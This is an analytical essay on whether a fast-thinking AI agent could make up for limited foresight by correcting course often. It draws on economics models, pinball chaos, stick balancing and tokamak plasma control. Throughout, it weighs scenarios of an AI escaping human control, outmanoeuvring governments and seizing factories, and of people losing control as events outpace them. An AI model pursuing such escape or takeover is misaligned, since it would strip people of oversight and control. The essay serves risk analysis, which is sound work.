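# Agent speed and long-horizon planning: whether faster feedback loops replace foresight

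## The argument that faster agents can plan in shorter steps

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. That goal may be minutes or years away. An agent can reach a distant goal in two ways. It can predict the whole course of events and make a plan that needs no changes, or it can set off in roughly the right direction and correct its course as it sees what happens, as a ship's navigator does. Most real planning mixes the two.

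Scenarios in which a very capable AI escapes human control and pursues its own aims usually involve plans that run for months or years against opposition. Sceptics answer that the world becomes unpredictable over such periods, even for a machine. A common reply is that a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than people could correct its course so often that it would hardly need to predict. But much of the time between corrections is spent waiting, which faster thinking does not shorten.

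### Why skill may count for less over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue against the view that an AI with long-term plans would overpower everyone else. They expect AI systems to surpass people in programming, design and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI able to devise strategies that run for years. But its opponents would be people with their own AI tools, made for short tasks, and Barak and Edelman doubt that strategic foresight would give the long-range planner much of an advantage over them.

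They call a goal short-term if people can judge its product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Their central claim is that superior information processing brings diminishing returns as the time horizon grows. They illustrate this with a curve plotted against the horizon, which they call a "cartoon". Events become inherently more uncertain as the horizon lengthens, so even the best possible forecast gets worse. The skill, data and computing power needed to reach that best forecast increase at first, but at some finite horizon the system becomes unpredictable. Beyond that point, the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, such as assuming that the weather on a given day next year will be average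 for the season. A brilliant forecaster can therefore beat a mediocre one by a wide margin at moderate horizons, but by almost nothing at long ones.

Barak and Edelman's main example is weather. Heavy numerical models are useful for forecasting days to weeks ahead, but further out their forecasts move back towards the average. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which heads of companies with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. If long-range decisions depended mainly on processing information quickly, they reason, firms would pick their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent.

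The Swedish figures are weak support, because the scores in the same table rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations for the smallest companies to 0.85 for the largest, and because human test scores are little evidence about a mind outside the human range. The weather example is better, but weather has become predictable further ahead. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) notes that five-day forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Something similar holds for politics. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reports that the best amateurs in a large forecasting tournament predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days away. So even among people, skill can triple the useful forecasting horizon. But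 skill does not extend it indefinitely. Sotala also quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on an earlier study in which experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

Readers on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, raised two further objections under *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*. One accepted that extra intelligence helps little at very long range but argued that it helps most at intermediate range, where good predictions exist but are hard to make. It is then an open question how much of a rival's plan falls in that range. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time without settling into a steady state, which gives a long-range planner something to aim at besides noise. Barak replied that a simple baseline captures the predictable part of such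 trends about as well as an elaborate model does. That reply works for forecasting a trend, but it is less clear that it works for an agent that wants a larger share of the growth than its rivals, since a baseline for the whole economy contains no information about how to get one.

Barak and Edelman illustrate their view with two imaginary companies. In one, human managers use an AI adviser that simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve some measure the managers understand. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to raise market share. In the other company, an AI chief executive picks the best long-term strategy, which need not improve anything measurable along the way. There may be no short explanation of why the strategy is good, just as the only justification for giving up a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.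 The company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end, so the owners have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see a plausible future for the adviser but little to no evidence for the benefits of the chief executive's kind of strategy, because chance events in the real world would upset any plan that depends on so many branches.

Neither company has an executive with no grand strategy at all who simply reviews the firm's position far more often than its rivals can.

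### Minds that see people in slow motion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a mind a "speed superintelligence", meaning one that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and that it might cope in part by being tiny or by living in a virtual environment, where events can happen fast enough for it. Barak and Edelman liken the idea to a processor's clock speed, and so treat speed as one more source of computing power.

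*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimates of what a faster mind could do. A simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup in front of a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed, and the mind watches it fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter to that mind.) Meanwhile, the mind orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. It does not catch the cup, because that would require a hand that moves as fast as it thinks, and the replacement will still take the usual time to arrive.

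The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a similar comparison to persuade people that advanced AI is dangerous. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* describes how Critch shows them a slow-motion film in which people barely move, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world that decide and act 10 million times faster than humans. In one calendar year, those systems would have 10 million years of their own time, and the humans around them would look like plants or rocks. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people and found it more persuasive than any single story of how AI might go wrong, because listeners can always think of a way to prevent one particular outcome.

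Readers of the post questioned the number. It seems to come from dividing the billion cycles per second of a computer chip by the roughly 100 firings per second of a brain cell, which compares components rather than whole minds. One reader thought 100 times was a far safer guess. Another calculated from the camera's frame rate that the film slows events only about 26 times, which suggests that even a modest speed difference is striking. The more serious objection was to the word "act". Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a military drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, and existing drones cannot fly that fast at all. An AI that has to persuade people must also wait for them to answer. Others replied that an AI that found ways around slow humans would beat one that did not, and that a fast mind could hold thousands of conversations at once.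 Both sides are probably right, but their exchange leaves open how much an AI gains when only its thinking is fast.

### The speed reply as a chain of premises

Sotala comes closest to offering speed as an answer to the sceptics. He accepts that no AI could draw up a master plan that covers every contingency, but argues that it could still adapt to new situations and react to them faster than its human adversaries. He notes that strong players of most games can't compute a winning strategy from the first move either, yet they beat novices by responding better as the position changes.

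World time is time measured by an ordinary clock, as opposed to the time a fast mind would experience. The goal horizon is the world time between starting a plan and reaching its goal, such as ten days for a ship to cross an ocean. A feedback loop is one round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing what the action did. On the ship, the navigator takes a position, works out a heading, turns the wheel and takes a position again. The loop time is the world time that one round takes. Part of it is external delay, which faster thinking does not shorten, such as the time a heavy ship takes to respond to its rudder. The speed factor is how many times faster than a person an agent does the thinking part of a loop.

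The effective horizon is how far ahead an agent must predict before it can see the result of an action and correct it. For the navigator, that is perhaps an hour, although the port is ten days away. When the true result arrives late, an agent may rely on an early signal, a quick measurement used in place of the result, as a sailor uses a compass between two position fixes. Adjustment cost is the resources an agent needs to change course after acting. A ship at sea needs only a little fuel, but the adjustment cost is very high for a ship that has run onto rocks, as it is whenever an action cannot be undone.

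In an unstable system, errors multiply instead of adding up steadily as a ship's drift does. The error growth time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) if nobody corrects it. Over ten error growth times, the error grows by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If an agent cuts the error back to its starting size once every error growth time, the error never exceeds about 2.7 times that size.

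With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The error in a prediction grows with the distance ahead, and in an unstable system it multiplies by about 2.7 in every error growth time.
2. When an agent observes the actual state of the world and adjusts its action, the error falls back to a small size, which depends on how well the agent can measure and act.
3. An agent that keeps correcting therefore has to predict only as far as its next correction. Its effective horizon is about one loop time, however long the goal horizon may be.
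4. An agent with a higher speed factor has a shorter loop time and fits more corrections into the same goal horizon.
5. So a faster agent needs less foresight than a slower one to reach the same distant goal.

Nobody in the debate disputes the sceptics' premise that errors grow. The claim that corrections undo this growth has support even for chaotic systems. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum that rapid vibration holds upright. But the agent must be able to measure what has gone wrong and have the resources to correct it. Barak and Edelman touch on this when they explain that game-playing programs learn so well because they can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world.

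The ship example also assumes that progress can be measured. A navigator knows where the port is and can tell from any position whether the ship has come closer, but many goals offer no such measure. In the Alignment Forum discussion, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures of progress can explain it. Frequent checking is of little use to an agent following such a strategy, because the intermediate results look no better than failure, as a chess position does just after a queen sacrifice. Speed helps with strategies that an agent can divide into short stretches, each ending in a sign of progress. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at exactly this kind of work, where someone can check the result of each stretch. The argument from speed is therefore compatible with their claim about foresight, since it concludes only that a long-range goal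 does not need much foresight.

### How many corrections fit into a plan

The premise that faster thinking shortens the loop is a matter of arithmetic:

loop time = observing + thinking + acting + external delay

corrections = goal horizon / loop time

A speed factor of 1,000 divides the thinking time by 1,000. Observing and acting may also get faster where they consist of reading a result or typing an order, but any time spent waiting for a sensor or a motor counts as external delay. The two examples below count reading and typing as thinking, so each loop has only two components, thinking time and external delay. The factor of 1,000 keeps the arithmetic simple and does not describe the speed of present AI agents.

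| Loop | Corrections per year at human speed | At a speed factor of 1,000 | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of thinking, nine days of waiting | 36.5 | about 40.6 | about 40.6 |
| One hour of thinking, a one-minute test | about 8,600 | about 496,000 | 525,600 |

In the loop with the nine-day wait, the thousandfold faster agent saves almost the whole day of thinking, but each round still takes just over nine days, so it makes only 11 per cent more corrections. In the loop with the one-minute test, the same agent cuts each round from 61 minutes to just over one and makes nearly 58 times as many corrections. However fast the agent becomes, the number of corrections can grow at most by a factor of 1 + original thinking time / external delay. Amdahl's law in computer engineering describes the same limit for a program when only part of it runs faster. In the loop with the one-minute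 test, a speed factor of 60 makes the thinking as short as the test and already allows half of the maximum number of corrections, so any further speedup can at most double that number.

How much these savings reduce the need for foresight depends on how fast errors grow. If the system with the nine-day loop has an error growth time of two days, a small error grows about 148-fold between corrections at human speed and still grows about 90-fold at a speed factor of 1,000. If the system with the one-minute test has an error growth time of ten minutes, an error grows roughly 450-fold between corrections at human speed but only by 11 per cent at a speed factor of 1,000. Speed replaces foresight almost entirely in the second system but barely reduces the need for it in the first.

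A fast agent can keep thinking while it waits for results. At a speed factor of 1,000, nine days give it almost 25 years of thinking time. It can run a thousand trials in parallel, though the results will still take nine days to arrive. It can also work out in advance how to respond to each possible result. This is valuable, but it is still foresight, so it has diminishing returns to the extent that Barak and Edelman are right about them.

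Sotala considers a related worry, which he attributes to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, that knowledge comes from interaction with the world and interaction takes time. He answers that an AI can get much of its feedback from records. Chess players improve more by guessing the moves in published games than by playing, and an AI could test its predictions against the large amount of human behaviour recorded on the internet. He grants that physics would probably need new experiments. Records are a good source for learning how people or markets generally behave. They are less useful to an agent in the middle of a plan, which needs to know how one particular person has responded to what it did yesterday, because no archive contains that information.

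The formula also applies to people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) sets out the same idea for humans ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Advancing AI may make events move faster, but people need time to notice a problem, understand it and adjust course. If events move too fast for them to do this, they lose control of the outcome, and an outcome that nobody controls will probably be bad for humans. AI Impacts compares this to driving. A car travels some distance before the driver reacts and further while braking, so even perfect brakes can't stop it in time if the driver reacts too late.

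One counterargument on the same page is that AI would also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. This is Barak and Edelman's picture of humans equipped with AI tools, and it holds as long as no person has to act within the loop. If someone working around the clock must approve each step in the loop with the one-minute test, and takes ten minutes each time, the loop lasts about eleven minutes and the number of corrections falls from 496,000 a year to about 47,500. People could avoid this loss by letting their tools make the decisions instead of them.

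### A formal model of correcting instead of foreseeing

Economists have studied the tradeoff between foresight and correction without reference to AI. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) ask how valuable accurate forecasts of the distant future are to a decision-maker who can revise her decisions as it approaches. Their examples are firms that face changing prices and local planners who adapt to a changing climate. They argue that great uncertainty about the long run does not by itself mean that policymakers need better long-run forecasts, though policymakers tend to assume it does.

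In the model, time passes in periods. In each period there is a best setting for some quantity, such as a firm's output or the level of a tax, and the best setting moves about in ways the decision-maker cannot control. Write *θ* for the best setting in the current period, *X* for the setting she chooses and *X*₀ for the one she had before. Her loss for the period is

½(*X* − *θ*)² + ½*α*(*X* − *X*₀)²

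The first part is the penalty for being badly adapted to present conditions. The second is the penalty for adjusting, weighted by *α*. This second penalty grows with the square of the change, so one jump of ten units incurs ten times the penalty of ten one-unit steps combined. She therefore has a reason to look ahead. If she knows the best setting will be far away in ten periods, she can reduce the adjustment penalty by starting to move now.

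At the end of every period she receives a new forecast for each future period, and forecasts for near periods may be more accurate than those for distant ones. A period ten steps away gets a forecast now, another when it is nine steps away, and so on until it arrives. The distant forecasts can be useful to her only if adjusting *X* is costly. If adjustment costs nothing, she can wait and set *X* to the latest estimate of *θ*.

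Millner and Heyen, in the 2018 working-paper version, derive the best policy exactly. The new setting is a weighted average of the old setting and the best settings expected for the present and all later periods, with weights that shrink by a constant factor each period. For *α* = 3 and a discount factor of 0.95 (a loss next period counts for 95 per cent of the same loss now), their formula gives a factor of about 0.55. The expectation for ten periods ahead therefore gets about a quarter of one per cent of the weight given to the expectation for the present. An adjustment cost of *α* = 3 is already high enough that the decision-maker follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best setting.

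The value of the forecasts themselves is harder to work out. Long-range forecasts can look more valuable than short-range ones if one judges each forecast on its own and ignores the later ones that will replace it, a result that surprised even Millner and Heyen. The distant future is more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it, and an early warning allows a slow and cheap adjustment. These advantages can outweigh the discounting of distant losses.

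The result changes once the calculation includes later forecasts. Millner and Heyen give the decision-maker a hypothetical budget of forecasting accuracy to divide between near and distant periods as she chooses. She allocates most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead and, even at very high adjustment costs, very little to anything beyond ten. Accurate short-range forecasts help with present decisions and also make up for earlier long-range errors as the distant periods approach. Millner and Heyen therefore conclude that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large.

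This model puts the speed reply in mathematical form, and it is good evidence that the reply is more than a hopeful analogy. Three assumptions limit how widely it applies. First, every mistake can be corrected, though with some loss. The American Economic Association's article contrasts this with a farmer, who chooses a crop once and cannot change it when the weather turns two months later, so the long-range forecast matters most. Second, the decision-maker learns at the end of each period how well she did, so results are never delayed. Third, her actions do not affect her environment. Millner and Heyen say that their lessons apply less to large entities whose actions alter the uncertainties around them, such as the world as a whole cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. An AI in conflict with governments would be another such entity, because its opponents would change their behaviour in response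 to each of its moves.

### When the cost of changing course depends on the calendar

Millner and Heyen measure time in periods without fixing their length. A period could be a day for weather forecasts or a quarter for inflation, so one to four periods ahead could mean up to four days or up to a year. Whether an agent with a one-minute loop needs to look only four minutes ahead depends on how the adjustment cost changes as periods get shorter.

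Suppose a firm wants to raise its output by ten units over ten days, and let *α* be 2, so that each step costs the square of its size. One jump of ten units costs 100, while ten daily steps of one unit cost 10 in total. A fast agent that splits the same change into a thousand steps of a hundredth of a unit pays only 0.1. In general, *N* equal steps divide the cost of a single jump by *N*, so an agent that acts often enough can make a change of any size at almost no cost. This is the most favourable case for speed, and it assumes that the cost of a step depends only on its size, no matter how soon it follows the previous one.

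Many changes, such as hiring and training staff, building a plant or turning a large ship, cost more when they are done in fewer days. Suppose a firm pays for each day according to the square of that day's rate of change. Changing by one unit a day for ten days costs 10. If an agent divides each day into a hundred or a million smaller steps, the rate is still one unit a day and the bill is still 10. The bill falls only if the change is spread over more days, so the agent has to start earlier and must know earlier what change is needed.

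The effect on foresight follows from the formula for the best policy, if the loss from bad adaptation also builds up with world time and there is no discounting. When periods become a thousand times shorter, the loss from one period of bad adaptation falls by a factor of 1,000, and the penalty for a change of a given size within one period rises by the same factor. Relative to the loss from bad adaptation, *α* therefore rises by a factor of a million. With daily periods and *α* = 3, the weight on future conditions falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 1.7 periods, or 1.7 days. With periods of a thousandth of a day, the same fall takes about 1,700 periods, which is also 1.7 days. The fast agent looks as far ahead as the slow one but recalculates more often.

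The faster agent still learns of a change sooner and begins to respond at once, while a slower agent would lose up to a day. That helps a lot if the best setting changes within the day and very little if it drifts over months. An agent that runs a shipyard is limited mostly by calendar time, whereas one that edits a computer program is limited mostly by the number of steps it takes, because nothing physical has to move and a thousand small edits need take no more effort than one large one.

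## Pinball, stick balancing and fusion plasma: correcting what cannot be predicted

Millner and Heyen's decision-maker may lag behind the best setting, but her mistakes do not multiply while she waits for the next period, whereas errors in an unstable physical system do. Such systems give the sceptics their best evidence, because physicists can show that some motions become unpredictable within a second for any intelligence. But engineers have long controlled some unstable systems, often with very fast but unintelligent equipment.

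### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a simple version of the sceptical calculation. It concerns chaos, motion in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Three round disks with a radius of 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps of at least 5 cm between them. The player launches a ball that never loses speed and tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible, but cannot touch it again.

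Imagine two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces in slightly different directions at those points, and the two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. After crossing a gap of length *L* they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With a gap of 5 cm and a radius of 2 cm, this is five times the original distance, and the same thing happens at every bounce:

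error after *N* bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk may miss it. Better engineering cannot make the starting error much smaller, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, even with a perfect simulation of the table.

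Better measurement helps little on the way to that limit, because each further predictable bounce requires a fivefold improvement in precision. If a workshop can place the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, fewer than five bounces are predictable. A thousand times the precision adds only about four more, since four bounces multiply an error by 625. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the general point that reducing the initial uncertainty of a chaotic system extends prediction time only logarithmically.

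A ball moving at one metre per second crosses a 5 cm gap in 0.05 seconds. The error growth time is then about 0.03 seconds, and the ball reaches the twelve-bounce limit in 0.6 seconds.

Heninger concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits skill, and a superintelligence would soon reach that limit too. Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, steady it, and shoot it up a particular ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. Heninger finds this rather boring to watch and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

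### A ball that somebody can touch

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this last observation undermines the argument. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't show how well an agent can play. Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the answer had been 120 bounces instead of 12, which suggests to Gwern that the number is irrelevant to the argument. According to Gwern, professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same reasoning, with "humans" in place of "superintelligence", would show that people cannot make plans.

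Gwern argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. An agent that acts very quickly can manage with crude forecasts and weak pushes, while a slow one needs either better forecasts or enough force to undo a large error. One of Gwern's examples is a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without having to predict its opponent's choice. A high-speed camera detects the shape that the human hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape in time. Gwern also points out that the same sensitivity that lets a slight disturbance throw a chaotic system far off course lets a slight but well-timed push bring it back.

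Suppose a magnet under Heninger's pinball table could nudge the ball after every bounce, guided by a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre. On Heninger's figures, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, which is small compared with the disk's radius of 20 millimetres, and the next nudge would remove most of it. By predicting only one bounce ahead, the device could keep the ball among the disks for thousands of bounces. The limit on prediction would still hold, but the device would not need to predict any further. Heninger's result therefore limits the skill only of a player who cannot act between the launch and the outcome.

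AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation as Heninger's essay, partly accepts this. It says an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. It also says someone could partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting the intervention daily as new uncertainties grow. On Barak and Edelman's thesis about long horizons, it accepts that chaos makes extra intelligence less of an advantage than one might expect, but doubts that the advantage is close to zero.

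Heninger's argument remains strong against plans that depend on a single action. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI locked in a box makes one remark to a visitor. The remark slightly changes the visitor's tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI controlling factories. AI Impacts is right to call this plan ridiculous because, as with the launched pinball, the AI acts once and cannot correct course afterwards. AI Impacts also estimates that chaotic activity in nerve cells multiplies small uncertainties within less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI in a long conversation is better placed because it observes how the person reacts to each remark and needs to predict only well enough to choose the next one.

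### What a delay costs

The imaginary magnet acts before the ball reaches the next disk. Real controllers always act on information that is slightly out of date, because measuring, calculating and moving all take time. In the simplest unstable system, an error *x*₀ that nobody corrects grows as

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀*e*ᵖᵗ

where *p* is the growth rate, equal to 1 divided by the error growth time. If *T* is the total delay between a measurement and the response to it, the error multiplies by *e*ᵖᵀ before the response can have any effect. A delay of three error growth times, for example, multiplies it by 20.

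In *To react or not to react?*, Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014) apply this formula to people balancing a heavily damped stick on a computer screen. They note that a delay that is short compared with the error growth time only makes the stick swing a little more widely.

A controller can try to make up for a long delay by predicting. If it knows that its latest measurement is a quarter of a second old, it can estimate where the system has probably gone since then and respond to that estimate. But the calculation magnifies any measurement error by the same exponential factor. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that for measurement noise at the most harmful frequency, the amplification is at least *e*ᵖᵀ. The bound holds however the controller makes its decisions, so it applies equally to a person, a simple circuit and a superintelligence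 with the same sensors and delay. This restricts Gwern's principle of substitution, because better prediction can replace speed only up to a point. Beyond that, an agent needs a shorter delay, more accurate sensors or a more stable system.

For a light stick 1.5 metres long, Leong and Doyle's model gives an error growth time of about 0.32 seconds. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, the amplification is at least 2.6. The bound also depends on where the person looks, because even a prompt measurement can be a poor guide to what the system is doing. At some points low on the stick, the hand's movement can cancel the stick's, so the stick seems to stand still while it is falling. According to the formula, looking a third of the way up instead of near the top raises the minimum amplification from 2.6 to about 15. A person watching the upper part would need a delay of almost 0.9 seconds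 to do as badly.

### The shortest stick a person can balance

Stick balancing lets researchers test these ideas on people. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (2016), Milton, Meyer and colleagues recruited 66 students to balance wooden sticks on a fingertip while seated, then studied six who became exceptionally good at it. To measure the delay, they had three of these six students try to keep a 91 cm stick upright while wearing glasses that instantly turned opaque for half a second. The students made their first corrective movement about 0.23 seconds after they could see again.

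Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones because they fall faster. All six experts could balance a 39 cm stick until the researchers stopped the trial at four minutes. Two of them managed it with a 32 cm stick, and nobody could with a stick shorter than 20 cm.

Milton and colleagues also estimate that even their best subjects could not see the stick lean towards or away from them until the angle reached about 0.8 degrees. By the time the hand responds, the lean of a 56 cm stick has grown by a factor of 1.78, to about 1.4 degrees. This is less than the factor of 3.3 given by the simple exponential formula, because a stick that starts from rest takes a moment to pick up speed.

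How short a stick can someone balance with a given delay? The simplest rule is to push in proportion to the stick's lean and to how fast the lean is changing, using values that are one delay old. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick that this rule can hold upright:

critical length = ¾*gT*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is equivalent to a limit on the delay, which must stay below about 1.4 error growth times. For a delay of 0.23 seconds, the critical length is 39 cm.

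Two of the experts did better than that. A 32 cm stick has an error growth time of about 0.15 seconds, so their delay was close to 1.6 error growth times. Milton and colleagues think that these experts probably predict. After long practice, the brain has a model of how the stick responds to the hand, and it uses the hand's recent movements to estimate where the stick is now. (A rule that also used the stick's acceleration would fit the results even better, but people are bad at seeing acceleration.)

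In theory, this prediction helps as much as a fairly small gain in speed. With the simple rule, a person could balance the 32 cm stick if their delay fell from 0.23 to 0.21 seconds, a reduction of about 9 per cent. The two experts needed 30 and 85 days of practice to balance it through skill. The comparison probably understates what they had learned, because it assumes that an unskilled person could follow the simple rule perfectly, which nobody can do.

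Kovacs and colleagues tested the square law by asking 27 people to balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse, with added delays of up to 0.3 seconds. The participants' own delay averaged 0.27 seconds, and the equipment accounted for another 0.12. According to the formula, someone who followed the simple rule perfectly could balance a 1.1-metre stick without the added delay but would need a 3.5-metre stick with the longest. For 21 of the 27 people, the shortest stick they could balance rose closely in line with the square of the total delay. Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives, which Kovacs and colleagues attribute to errors in judging the stick's motion and in moving the hand. At a delay of about 0.3 seconds, a 10 per cent error in how strongly someone responds to the lean raises the length of the shortest stick they can balance from 0.7 to 1.7 metres.

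Now suppose an agent has a tenth of the human experts' delay, or 0.023 seconds.

| | Delay of 0.23 s | Delay of 0.023 s |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stick with the simple rule | 39 cm | 3.9 mm |
| Exponential growth factor for a 32 cm stick over one delay | 4.8 | 1.17 |

If an agent reacts ten times faster, the critical length, or the shortest stick it can balance, falls a hundredfold. But a stick a hundred times shorter falls only ten times as fast, so the agent can control a system in which errors grow up to ten times faster. Balancing the shorter stick takes about the same hand acceleration, but the hand has to change that acceleration ten times as quickly.

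Thinking ten times faster would not achieve this by itself, because thinking takes up only part of the 0.23 seconds. Leong and Doyle identify visual processing as the largest part of the human delay, and faster processing would shorten that part. But signals would still have to travel along the nerves, and muscles would still have to contract. If those steps took 0.05 seconds, an agent with instant thinking and a human arm could use the simple rule to balance a stick as short as about 1.8 cm, but not one of 3.9 mm.

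### Controlling chaos with old measurements

A chaotic system never settles down, but it occasionally passes close to an unstable path, one that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it but that is as hard to stay on as a stick is to balance upright. In 1990 the physicists Ott, Grebogi and Yorke proposed a way to keep a system on such a path. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen path, then holds it there with very small adjustments.

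Claussen (2007), in *Poincaré-based control of delayed measured systems*, explains the method and what delay does to it. Once in every round, the controller measures the distance *x* between the system and the path. If the controller did nothing, the distance would be *λx* one round later, where *λ* is the growth factor for one round. The controller can also change some setting of the system, such as a voltage, by a small amount *r*, which shifts the next distance by *μr*:

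next distance = *λx* + *μr*

If the controller sets *r* to −*λx*/*μ*, the next distance is zero. With fresh measurements, this works for any growth factor, as long as the system is close enough to the path for the equation to hold.

It stops working when the measurements are late. If each measurement is *n* rounds old, Claussen finds that the same method can succeed only when

*λ* < 1 + 1/*n*

The growth factor must be below 2 if measurements are one round old, and below 1.2 if they are five rounds old. With old measurements, the controller overshoots because it keeps pushing against a deviation that its earlier pushes have already changed. The pinball's growth factor is 5, so a magnet following this rule would lose the ball if its measurements were only one bounce old, although it could hold the ball with fresh ones. Claussen also expresses the limit as a delay, which must be shorter than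 one error growth time. This is close to the stick's limit of 1.4 error growth times, although the two systems have little in common.

One way round the limit is for the controller to act, wait for the result and only then act again. But the error keeps growing during the wait. With measurements one bounce old, the pinball's growth factor between corrections would rise from 5 to 25, and each correction would have to be stronger to match. The controller can also use a record of its recent adjustments to calculate where the system is now, much as the expert stick balancers seem to do. In theory, this works for any delay and any growth factor, but only if the system is already very close to the path when control begins. The range within which control works shrinks by a factor of *λ* for each round of delay. With a growth factor of 5 and a delay of three rounds, the range is 125 times narrower,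 so the controller has to wait much longer for the system to enter it.

Claussen reports that this approach worked in experiments on an electronic circuit and an electrical discharge in a plasma. Prediction can evidently replace speed in these systems, but the demands on it grow exponentially with the delay.

### Ten thousand corrections a second

Gwern's best example of fast control is the tokamak, a nuclear fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma away from the walls of its chamber. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Its turbulence is chaotic, and nobody can predict the details for long. Gwern argues that tokamaks are still possible because high-speed control systems can keep the plasma in place without having to predict all of its behavior.

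One problem is very similar to balancing a stick. A plasma whose cross-section is taller than it is wide holds its heat better than a round one, so engineers use magnetic coils above and below to stretch it. But if the plasma drifts slightly upwards, the pull from above gets stronger and the pull from below gets weaker, so the plasma moves up faster. Physicists call this the vertical instability. The metal walls slow the plasma, because its movement induces electric currents in them that push back. The coils must then return it to its position. If they fail, the plasma hits the wall and the experiment ends, sometimes with damage to the machine.

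*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, published in 2022 by Degrave and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, describes a neural network that did this job. Engineers had previously designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. The network learned to control all three together by trial and error in a simulator, then ran a real tokamak, TCV, without further training. It read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages on 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

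A controller on such a schedule has a tenth of a millisecond for each decision, which leaves no time for deliberation. The network that ran on TCV was small. The heavy computation took place beforehand in the simulator, where the network's responses were designed intelligently enough that they could run more like reflexes. This agrees with Gwern's remark that plasma control systems are fast but not very smart.

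TCV's plasmas last a few seconds at most. In a two-second plasma, the controller makes 20,000 corrections. If the error growth time were, say, one millisecond, an error would grow by about 11 per cent between corrections. A person with the stick balancers' delay of 0.23 seconds would respond after 230 growth times, long after the plasma had hit the wall.

A controller that could not make corrections would soon lose the plasma, however precise its first measurement. If it measured the plasma's height to within the width of an atom and received no further measurements, the error would reach ten centimetres in about 21 milliseconds. If it measured the height only to within a millimetre, this would take about 5 milliseconds. Making the measurement ten million times more precise therefore adds only 16 milliseconds, because prediction time grows with the logarithm of precision, as in Heninger's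 pinball analysis. Unlike the ball in that analysis, the plasma can be corrected as it moves, and regular corrections with the millimetre sensor can keep it in place for the whole two seconds.

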